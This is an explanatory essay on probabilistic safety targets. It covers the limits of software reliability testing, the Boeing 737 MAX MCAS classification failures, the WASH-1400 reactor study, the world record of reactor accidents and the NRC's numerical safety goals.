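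Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the diminishing returns of debugging. Testers tend to find the mistakes that cause frequent failures first, so later mistakes take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the mistakes each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new mistake, and only a long run without failures can rule that out.

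They do not think the target is unreasonable, given how many hours a fleet flies and how many critical systems each aircraft has. They also do not think that replacing software with hardware solves the problem, since equally complicated hardware would have design mistakes too. They argue that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the target.

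These limits are tightest for software that runs continuously. Flight controls process about ten inputs a second, so each hour of flight gives the software 36,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving only one input a day could complete the necessary tests in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore warns that where they can measure it, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce the risk.

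### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how this method can fail before anyone compares a probability with the target. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

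Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affected how the aircraft handled as it approached a stall. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing first designed the system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it activated only when both the nose angle and the acceleration were high. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and let it move the tail about four times as far, up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

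Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. This put the limit at about 10^-5 per hour instead of 10^-9, and the rule against single failures did not apply. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the classification also did not require Boeing to do a fault tree analysis or a failure modes and effects analysis of the condition. The MAX had two sensors measuring the nose angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The investigators concluded that the classification had not required Boeing to use both.

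The classification depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that the crew will respond successfully if a failure is recognisable and the response does not overload them, so the calculation includes no probability of human error. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the tail movement as a familiar kind of fault and counter it within about four seconds. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

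Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that a false reading also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. Pilots had to deal with these while working out what was wrong. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. This shows that recovery was possible, but the analysis had assumed that pilots would recover reliably.

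After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a correction, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 60,000 hours, the rate would be about 5 × 10^-8 crashes per flight hour, which is about 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition and 1/200 of the limit for a major one.

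While Boeing worked on new software, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and relied on its instructions to pilots. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came less than five months after the first, when fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service. At 3,000 hours a year each, they would have flown about 500,000 hours in that time, and the FAA's estimate would imply roughly a one-in-40 chance of a crash. The second crash suggests that the FAA was still too optimistic, though one accident cannot prove the estimate wrong. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

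Boeing never applied the 10^-9 limit to an unintended MCAS activation, because wrong assumptions about pilots led it to classify that failure as major rather than catastrophic. The crashes therefore do not show that the limit was too lax, and tightening it to 10^-10 would have made no difference. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor, whatever its calculated reliability.

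The FAA did not catch the mistake. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about how MCAS worked. Only one of the two later stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

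Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new critical feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour on which the feature relies. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the act penalises managers who interfere with them. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements the act's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and should not use pilot action as a substitute for sound design.

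## How reactor accident probabilities are calculated, and what the accident record shows

Nuclear regulators took up probability later than aviation regulators did. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted reactors and also regulated them until the NRC took over in 1975, told Congress that public safety depended on designers recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, reducing the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and protecting the public if one happened anyway. The AEC did not define the acceptable minimum. It also did not estimate the risk it was accepting because, according to an NRC history, it had too little operating experience and no method for doing so.

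Designers worked instead from a fixed list of severe accidents, now called design basis accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. For each one, they had to show, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the plant would stay within set limits, such as a maximum temperature for the metal tubes around the fuel and a maximum radiation dose at the site boundary. The analysis left out any accident that was not on the list. The method analyzed consequences rigorously but likelihood only roughly, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006).

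The AEC's early attempts to calculate accident probabilities failed. One estimate from the 1960s implied two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another put the probability between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per reactor-year, and even the higher figure means one accident in 100 million reactor-years. AEC staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

### Farmer's limit line

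In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed that designers consider the whole range of possible accidents, and that the larger an accident's radioactive release, the lower its permitted frequency should be. He measured releases in curies of iodine-131, one of the most dangerous volatile substances that a damaged reactor gives off. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, his limit was a line with a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic axes, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer (10^1.5 ≈ 32).

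Suppose the line allowed a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years. It would also allow 10,000 curies once in about 32,000 years and 100,000 curies once in a million years. The average releases per year from these accidents would be 1 curie, 0.32 curies and 0.1 curies respectively, so the largest accidents would contribute least to the total. Farmer also proposed an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, or one per reactor per century.

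Farmer's line, like the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft, applied to each accident separately and did not cap the total risk. Farmer expected only a few accidents to lie close to the line. In later papers, British analysts changed its slope to −1, which makes each tenfold range of release sizes contribute equally to the total risk, and assumed that accidents filled every range up to some largest release.

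The line also did not depend on how many people lived near the plant. Beattie (1975) tried to connect the line to the choice of sites. Beattie assumed that a reactor just met the limit, calculated the risk to the most exposed person, and found it negligible. But all of this required calculating how often a reactor would have each accident, and in 1967 nobody could do that for a whole plant.

### The Reactor Safety Study

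Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 gave the AEC a reason to try again to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. Some suggested that steam pressure could slow the flow of emergency cooling water into an overheating reactor, or that much of the water could escape through the broken pipe. The AEC tried and failed to keep the results from the public. During the controversy that followed, Senator John Pastore asked for an evaluation of reactor safety in terms of probabilities.

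The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, AEC safety adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Some AEC officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to another NRC history. That hope shaped how the team presented its results and later damaged the study's reputation.

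The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the two main American reactor types, and then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980.

The team concentrated on accidents that melt the fuel, because only those can release a large amount of radioactive material. The radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction shuts down, so the fuel still needs cooling. It can melt if a pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the emergency cooling fails. It can also melt if the shutdown or cooling systems fail after a "transient", a disturbance such as a loss of outside power that requires the reactor to shut down.

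The team drew event trees to find the ways a meltdown could happen. Unlike a fault tree, an event tree starts with a mishap and works forward, splitting at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability of failure at each split.

One example is a hole between half an inch and two inches across in the cooling system of a reactor like Surry. The team estimated its frequency at 10^-3 per reactor-year. If one occurs, pumps must first inject water from a tank. When the tank runs low, operators must switch the pumps to recirculate water that has collected inside the containment building. The team's results imply that injection would fail about 9 times in 1,000 and recirculation about 6 times in 1,000.

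| Injection | Recirculation | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 10^-3 × 0.991 × 0.994 | 9.9 × 10^-4 | Survives |
| Works | Fails | 10^-3 × 0.991 × 0.006 | 5.9 × 10^-6 | Melts |
| Fails | Irrelevant | 10^-3 × 0.009 | 9.0 × 10^-6 | Melts |

The probabilities of the two paths to a meltdown add up to about 1.5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, or one meltdown in 67,000 reactor-years. The team's own total for these small breaks, which included less likely paths and allowed for uncertainty, was 2 × 10^-5.

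The tree has three paths rather than four because recirculation cannot save a core that never received water. Larger trees shrink in the same way. In the study's example of a large pipe break, nothing works without electricity, and accounting for this removes about half of the conceivable sequences. It also raises the calculated risk, because the probability of one failure replaces the product of several probabilities.

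Extending the tree beyond the reactor gives very small probabilities. For a small break to cause the worst consequences in the study, the emergency cooling has to fail (about 10^-2), the containment has to fail in one of the more dangerous ways (about 10^-1), and bad weather has to coincide with a large exposed population (about 10^-3). Multiplying these by the 10^-3 for the break gives 10^-9 per reactor-year. The team argued that this result was more robust than it looked, because it would rise only about a hundredfold even if the safety systems always failed. That argument holds for the sequences on the tree, but it doesn't account for causes missing from the tree.

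### The data and the results

A few hundred reactor-years of experience was too little to establish failure rates for most parts, so the team took rates from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants and adjusted them for radiation and hot steam. For most of the rates, the high estimate was 10 or 100 times the low one, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a range for each result.

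Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a simpler safeguard that a Canadian working group proposed in 1978. It would have barred designers from claiming that a special safety system, such as emergency core cooling, would fail less often than once in 1,000 demands, even if their calculations showed a lower rate.

Rasmussen's team estimated the core melt frequency at 5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, or one in 20,000, with an upper bound of 3 × 10^-4. ("Core melt" then meant roughly what analysts now call core damage.) This was 50 times higher than the one in a million people had often quoted. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated safety analysis, contributed only about a tenth of the total. Small breaks and transients contributed much more, and human error or maintenance was important in about half of the safety systems.

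Some of the findings pointed to cheap improvements. At the Surry type of plant, two valves in a row separated reactor water at 2,250 pounds per square inch from emergency cooling pipes built for 600. If both valves failed, the pipes would burst outside the containment, and the plant would lose its coolant and part of its emergency cooling at the same time. One valve could fail without anybody knowing. This sequence had a frequency of only 4 × 10^-6 per reactor-year, but it was the main contributor to the plant's larger releases. Testing each valve monthly would have made it about 20 times less likely.

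The team also tried to check its total against experience. Commercial and military reactors together had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and the team took this to suggest a rate below 10^-3 per reactor-year. But a record of no accidents in 2,000 reactor-years gives 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 1.5 × 10^-3, and only about 200 of those years came from commercial plants of the kind in the study.

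In March 1975, months before the final version appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of its safety systems and showed how easily the list of causes could be incomplete. The team had too little data for a general estimate of fire risk, but it used this fire to calculate that similar ones would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, equal to 20 percent of its total from all other causes. It considered earthquakes, floods and tidal waves unlikely to affect the result because plants had to withstand them, although its own review had found some of the earthquake protection deficient. It left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate its probability.

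Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared 100 reactors with other hazards. The summary estimated the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million for the reactors, the same for meteorites, and one in 2,000 for air crashes. For a person living within 25 miles of a plant, it estimated the yearly chance of dying at one in 5 billion from a reactor accident and one in 4,000 from a car accident.

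These comparisons covered only deaths soon after an accident, because the team had no comparable figures for delayed deaths from the other hazards. According to tables elsewhere in the summary, an accident with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance across the 100 plants would cause about 170 fatal cancers a year. If that continued for 30 years, about 5,000 people would die. The charts that showed reactors to be about as safe as meteorites did not count these deaths.

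### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall asked for a re-examination of the summary, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported that September. They credited the study with making reactor safety more rational, identifying many possible accident sequences and creating a way to estimate risk, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. But they concluded that it had greatly understated its margins of error because of poor data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and questionable statistics. They also found that the executive summary did not fairly represent the full study.

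The group had said that nobody knew the risk as precisely as the study implied, not that the true risk was higher than 5 × 10^-5. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie similarly told Physics Today that the technique was "very useful" for comparing relative risks even where the data were too weak for a precise final number.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, called the study's peer review inadequate, and accepted the group's conclusion about its absolute risk values. It also told staff not to use the study's results uncritically in regulatory decisions. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), which contains instructions from the NRC's secretary, required staff to include the Lewis report and the new policy statement whenever they sent out the study.

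Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, equipment faults and human errors partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began as a transient and became a small loss of coolant, the kinds of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked above large pipe breaks. Two official inquiries, led by John Kemeny for President Carter and by Mitchell Rogovin for the NRC, recommended more analysis of the kind Rasmussen's team had done. Rogovin's group pointed out that the team's study had identified this kind of accident four years earlier, and criticised the NRC for being slow to use the method.

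The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its estimate of how likely a core melt was. American plants of these types had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 percent at the study's estimate of 5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, and about 11 percent at its upper bound. One accident isn't enough to show which figure was closer, but it gave no reason to think the margins of error were too wide. It gave more support to the team's prediction that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, since the containment held.

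### Calculated frequencies after Three Mile Island

The NRC reviewed the method in 1984 and found it well developed for accidents that begin with faults inside the plant, but weaker for external events such as earthquakes, fires and floods. For internal faults, the estimated core melt frequency was generally uncertain by about a factor of ten, not counting doubts about the models. For external events, the true value might be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate. The reviewers said core melts were too rare for anyone to validate the results directly.

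In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of every American plant to look for weaknesses. It strongly encouraged them to use PRA but allowed other methods. The request at first covered only internal faults, and the NRC later added earthquakes, fires and other external events. In 1990 it published new assessments of five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, with estimated core melt frequencies between 10^-5 and 10^-4 per reactor-year. These estimates still fell on both sides of Rasmussen's 5 × 10^-5, although data and methods had improved over the previous 15 years.

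Later figures are lower. One assessment of Wolsong 2, 3 and 4, South Korean reactors that started up in the late 1990s, gave 6.1 × 10^-6 for internal faults. Japanese utilities now report between 10^-6 and 10^-5 for their operating plants (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026, *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*). Westinghouse calculated about 5 × 10^-7 for the AP1000, an American design, which is a hundredth of the 1975 figure. Many regulators use 10^-4 as a yardstick for existing plants and often 10^-5 for new ones, according to a survey by Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. All of these later figures are below 10^-4, and most are below 10^-5.

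Part of this fall reflects real changes. The assessments exposed weaknesses specific to individual plants that owners could often fix with new procedures or small design changes. Operators also reduced the number of transients, the disturbances that can start an accident. Rasmussen's team assumed about ten transients a year at each reactor, whereas American reactors now average less than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year. If nothing else changes, cutting transients by 90% also cuts the expected number of meltdowns they cause by 90%.

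New designs remove whole branches of the tree. Loss of electrical power contributed 24 percent of the Wolsong figure, more than any other contributor. The AP1000 uses gravity and natural circulation to cool the core for three days without pumps or diesel generators, so losing power is much less dangerous.

Some of the fall in calculated probabilities came from analysts replacing pessimistic assumptions with better data, without making reactors safer. The figures also differ in scope. Those for internal faults leave out earthquakes and floods, and those for full-power operation leave out accidents during refuelling. Pressure to meet a target can also lower the figures. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "curse of 10^-6", in which utilities given that target would tailor their assessments, perhaps unconsciously, to meet it. They add that Japan's regulator comments on utilities' assessments but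 does not rigorously verify them.

### What the accident record shows

The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Most counts of core melts include three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. These accidents destroyed five reactors, three of them at Fukushima. Some counts add smaller accidents in which part of the fuel melted, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

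The table uses 20,000 reactor-years, except in the row that leaves out Chernobyl. That row also leaves out the roughly 600 reactor-years from all reactors of Chernobyl's type.

| What one counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents without Chernobyl | 2 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 1.2 × 10^-5 to 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| Major accidents | 3 | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 3.1 × 10^-5 to 4.4 × 10^-4 |
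| Reactors in major accidents | 5 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 8.1 × 10^-5 to 5.8 × 10^-4 |
| All seven accidents | 7 | 3.5 × 10^-4 | 1.4 × 10^-4 to 7.2 × 10^-4 |
| Reactors in all seven accidents | 9 | 4.5 × 10^-4 | 2.1 × 10^-4 to 8.5 × 10^-4 |

With three accidents, the rate is one per 6,700 reactor-years, or one every 17 years for 400 reactors. The intervals assume that events are independent and that the underlying rate never changed. Neither assumption is quite right, and the three Fukushima reactors did not fail independently.

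Fukushima should count once in an estimate of how often the world will have a nuclear disaster, but three times in a check of the calculated core damage frequencies, because those include every damaged reactor, even when several fail together. The interval for five reactors is too narrow, however, because the five were damaged in only three independent accidents.

Whether safety appears to have improved depends on whether we count accidents or melted cores. Reactors passed 10,000 reactor-years of operation around 2001. They had two major accidents before then and one since, but two core melts before then and three since. Neither difference is large enough to mean much.

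Published estimates differ for the same reasons. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted four major accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or one per 3,625 reactor-years. It rounded this to one per 5,000 and estimated that a major accident would occur every 10 to 20 years. Counting Fukushima as one accident would have given one per 7,250.

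Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, gave more weight to recent years and found that Fukushima raised the expected accident rate for the following year about tenfold. In a simple average of all years, going from two accidents to three raises the rate by about half. Giving older years much less weight makes an estimate very sensitive to the latest accident, but if all years count equally, the estimate cannot reflect improvements in safety.

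The usual objection to such averages is that they mix good reactors with bad. Only the Soviet Union built reactors of Chernobyl's design, which could surge in power under certain conditions and lacked a Western-style containment building. An estimate of the risk at an American or French plant can reasonably exclude Chernobyl, but this lowers the accident rate only from 1.5 × 10^-4 to 1.0 × 10^-4.

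Excluding Fukushima is harder to justify. Its reactors belonged to the same broad family as Peach Bottom, for which Rasmussen's team had calculated 3 × 10^-5. They failed because of a tsunami, a hazard the team had expected to matter little. Owners have since improved their flood defences, but every accident exposes a flaw that somebody then corrects, so an analyst who excluded accidents for that reason would always calculate a rate of zero.

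The record can still rule out some claims about the past. If every reactor had a core melt frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 900. At Rasmussen's 5 × 10^-5 the chance is 8 percent, and at 10^-4 it is 32 percent. The record is therefore consistent with an average of 10^-4 but very unlikely under an average of 10^-5. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods, and argues that no reasonable allowance for improving safety standards would reconcile the industry's calculations with the record.

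This means that today's lower figures of 10^-6 or 10^-5 rest almost entirely on analysis. They may still be right for the plants they describe, because the record includes many reactors that have since closed or changed, and most of the reactors in it never had a full assessment covering earthquakes and floods.

### How many reactor-years would confirm the calculations

If reactors run for N reactor-years without a core melt, we can be 95 percent confident that the core-melt rate is below about 3/N per reactor-year. Showing that the rate is below 10^-5 therefore takes about 300,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 750 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. Showing that it is below 10^-7 takes about 30 million reactor-years, or 75,000 years for the same fleet. A single core melt in that time would raise the requirement by more than half. Airlines build up experience much faster, and Downer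 considers this difference decisive.

Individual branches of the tree are easier to check, but even that takes time. By 1975, reactor shutdown systems had faced about 2,000 tests and real demands without failing. That record supported an upper bound of about 10^-3 on the probability of failure per demand, still ten times the 10^-4 that Rasmussen's team had calculated.

New reactor designs have the lowest calculated core melt frequencies and the least operating experience. The six AP1000s in China and the United States have run for a combined 40 or so reactor-years without a core melt. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only core melt rates above about one in 13 per reactor-year, some 150,000 times the calculated rate. By contrast, a meltdown in the design's first 1,000 reactor-years would be strong evidence that the analysts had missed something, because the chance of even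 one in that period is about one in 2,000 if the calculation is right.

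## How nuclear regulators set numerical safety goals

American regulators proposed a maximum frequency for serious reactor accidents before they had a usable way to calculate how often such accidents would happen. In 1973, two years before the Reactor Safety Study appeared, AEC staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, or 10^-6 per reactor-year. They defined a serious accident as one that caused radiation doses above those in the reactor siting rules, which were 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. A whole-body dose of 25 rem raises a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer by roughly one percentage point. With the 1,000 reactors that the AEC then expected the country to build, there would be at most one such accident every 1,000 years on average.

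In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same 10^-6 to Congress as an interim criterion. But according to the NRC's 2025 history of its safety goals, the committee defined a serious accident as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet. Such an accident is far worse than one that exceeds a dose limit, so this criterion was looser, even though the number was the same.

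### Three Mile Island and the trial goals

Neither proposal became policy. Seven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical goals for reactors. It conceded that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers would provide a standard for that judgment. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries then both urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly, and the agency promised a policy statement. The idea of numerical goals had circulated for years, and the inquiries made it an official project, although they did not supply the numbers.

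The advisory committee sent the NRC trial goals in October 1980. Its goal for large-scale fuel melting was 10^-4 per reactor-year. Because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can cause multiple failures, the committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant did much better. It therefore set a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactive material, so that safety would depend on containing accidents as well as preventing them.

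The committee set its limits for deaths by comparing reactors with coal. Estimates suggested that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and the committee took the bottom of that range as its upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant. It made the limits for early deaths five times stricter. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that caused 100 early deaths counted as about 250.

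Two industry proposals also arrived at 10^-4 per reactor-year, for different reasons. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. General Atomic, a reactor designer, wanted plants to withstand, without injuring the public, any accident with at least an even chance of happening during the projected lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. At 10^-4 per reactor-year, an even chance implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years. Since these arguments had little in common, their agreement is probably due in part to the habit of rounding to powers of ten.

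Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed relying more on plant owners' financial interest in safety. Starr argued that protecting the investment in a plant may require more safety than protecting the public, because a core meltdown ruins the owner even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. The NRC would still have to require measures that protect only the public, such as containment buildings and remote sites.

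### From draft to policy

In February 1982 the NRC published a draft with two qualitative goals. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The draft supported these goals with numerical guidelines. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to either neighbours' risk of prompt death from accidents or their risk of death from cancer. The probability of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 10^-4 per reactor-year.

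A 1983 revision kept these numbers for a two-year trial but made the core melt figure subordinate to the health figures. During the trial, the NRC barred its staff from using the goals in licensing and plant opponents from litigating them in its hearings.

The final policy statement of August 1986 kept the two health figures, now called quantitative health objectives, but left out the core melt figure, most likely because it would have become the stricter test. When NRC staff considered adding the figure back in 2000, Travers (2000) warned in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that 10^-4 could be more restrictive than the health objectives for most plants and so become a new safety standard by default.

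Instead of the number, the commissioners wrote that they wanted reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident. Read literally, this is more demanding than the figure they had dropped, because 100 reactors, each with a 10^-4 chance per year, would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such accident in 40 years. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal supported the statement but would have preferred a goal of no more than one severe core damage accident in the country every 100 years, which for about 100 reactors is the same 10^-4 per reactor per year.

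### Deriving the health objectives

In the early 1980s, accidents of all kinds killed roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, and cancer killed about 20 in 10,000. Taking 0.1 percent of each gives the two objectives as yearly risks:

Prompt death: 5 × 10^-4 × 0.001 = 5 × 10^-7

Death from cancer: 2 × 10^-3 × 0.001 = 2 × 10^-6

The death rates came from statistics, but the commissioners chose the 0.1 percent as a matter of policy. They thought a risk that low would cause no special concern to people living or working near a plant. They added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant.

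Because the objectives are fractions of other risks, they can change for reasons unrelated to reactors. By 2022 accidents killed nearly 7 Americans in 10,000 each year, largely because of drug overdoses. A strict recalculation would loosen the objective for prompt death to about 7 × 10^-7, but the nuclear industry's guidance still uses 5 × 10^-7.

The result also depends on whose risk analysts average. The objective for prompt death covers people within one mile of the site boundary, where a large release would be most dangerous. If nobody lives there, analysts assume that one person does. For cancer, the drafts averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final statement reduced the radius to 10 miles. This made the objective stricter, because the low risks of people farther from the plant no longer pulled down the average.

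Neither objective limits the total number of deaths. The cancer objective allows an average of 0.2 deaths a year if 100,000 people live within ten miles, and two if a million do. The advisory committee pointed this out in 1985, when it called the cancer figure a goal for individual risk, not societal risk. The NRC therefore guards against large totals only through its qualitative goal for societal risk and its separate preference for sites away from cities.

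### How core damage came to stand in for deaths

To check a plant against the health objectives, analysts must calculate how often the core melts, how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it, how many people evacuate and how many of the rest die. Each step adds uncertainty. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed a hierarchy in which simpler measures would stand in for the harder ones, with the goals stated in words at the top, followed by the health objectives, the frequency of a large release, and the performance of the plant itself.

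The commissioners accepted most of this in 1990. They called a core damage frequency below 10^-4, a figure they had removed in 1986, "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but said it should not be imposed as a requirement.

Some arithmetic shows why 10^-4 can stand in for the cancer objective. The two match if core damage gives the average person within ten miles a 2 percent chance of dying from cancer:

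10^-4 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^-6

For the Surry plant, the NRC calculated that chance at about 0.4 percent, even for a severe release from an open containment. For a plant at 10^-4, the resulting risk is 4 × 10^-7 a year, a fifth of the cancer objective. Such a plant therefore meets the objective even if its containment fails every time, provided the Surry figure is about right for its site.

Core damage frequency alone cannot guarantee the objective for prompt death, because a melt is much more dangerous if the containment fails before people have left. The NRC paired it with a frequency of 10^-5 for large releases that happen early. At Surry, such a release would give the average person within a mile about a 3 percent chance of prompt death, and

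10^-5 × 0.03 = 3 × 10^-7,

which is below the objective of 5 × 10^-7.

The substitute benchmark of 10^-4 per year also limits how often plants have to rely on their last barrier, which the health objectives do not do because they measure harm to neighbours. If only one core melt in 100 led to a large early release, and containments also limited most later releases, a plant could meet both health objectives with a core damage frequency of about 1.7 × 10^-3 per year. A fleet of 100 such plants would have a core melt every six years on average. Few of these accidents would kill anyone, but the public and the owners would be unlikely to accept them.

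### The large release guideline

In 1986 the commissioners also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years. The advisory committee had suggested this figure that April for a "very large" release. The policy statement did not define "large", and NRC staff spent years trying to define it.

The large-release guideline of 10^-6 was inconsistent with the rest of the hierarchy. The advisory committee's plan allowed a core melt frequency of 10^-4 and a one-in-ten chance that a melt would cause a large release. A plant that just met both limits would have a large-release frequency of 10^-5, ten times the guideline.

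It also fitted poorly with the health objectives. In 1990 the staff recommended defining a large release as one that could cause at least one prompt death outside the plant. Suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and that, once in a million years, a release kills one of them. Their average yearly risk is then 10^-9, which is 1/500 of the objective. At the same frequency, a release would have to kill 500 of them for the risk to reach the objective.

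In 1990 the commissioners knew that the large-release guideline was stricter than the health objectives, but they believed the difference was within a factor of ten. By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition of a large release would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives. The advisory committee agreed that a definition would either replace the existing goals or duplicate them, and the commissioners ended work on the definition in June 1993.

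The replacement, "large early release frequency", came from industry. The Electric Power Research Institute introduced it in a 1995 guide for utilities, and the NRC adopted it two years later. NRC staff defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release that happens before people nearby have been effectively evacuated, and so could harm them promptly. They set the guideline at 10^-5 per reactor-year, the value that existing risk assessments suggested would meet the prompt-death objective "without undue conservatism".

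The new guideline allows ten times the frequency of the old one and leaves out late releases. The old limit of 10^-6 had never been a requirement, so the change removed no legal protection at any operating plant. The NRC also arranged for its managers to look more closely at changes to plants whose large early release frequency was between 10^-6 and 10^-5. However, the definition of a large early release gives little weight to accidents like Fukushima, where the radiation killed nobody promptly but contaminated a large area. In 1997, NRC staff had raised the lack of a goal for land contamination, citing Chernobyl. They raised it again in 2000 but advised against a numerical goal because their methods for predicting contamination were too weak.

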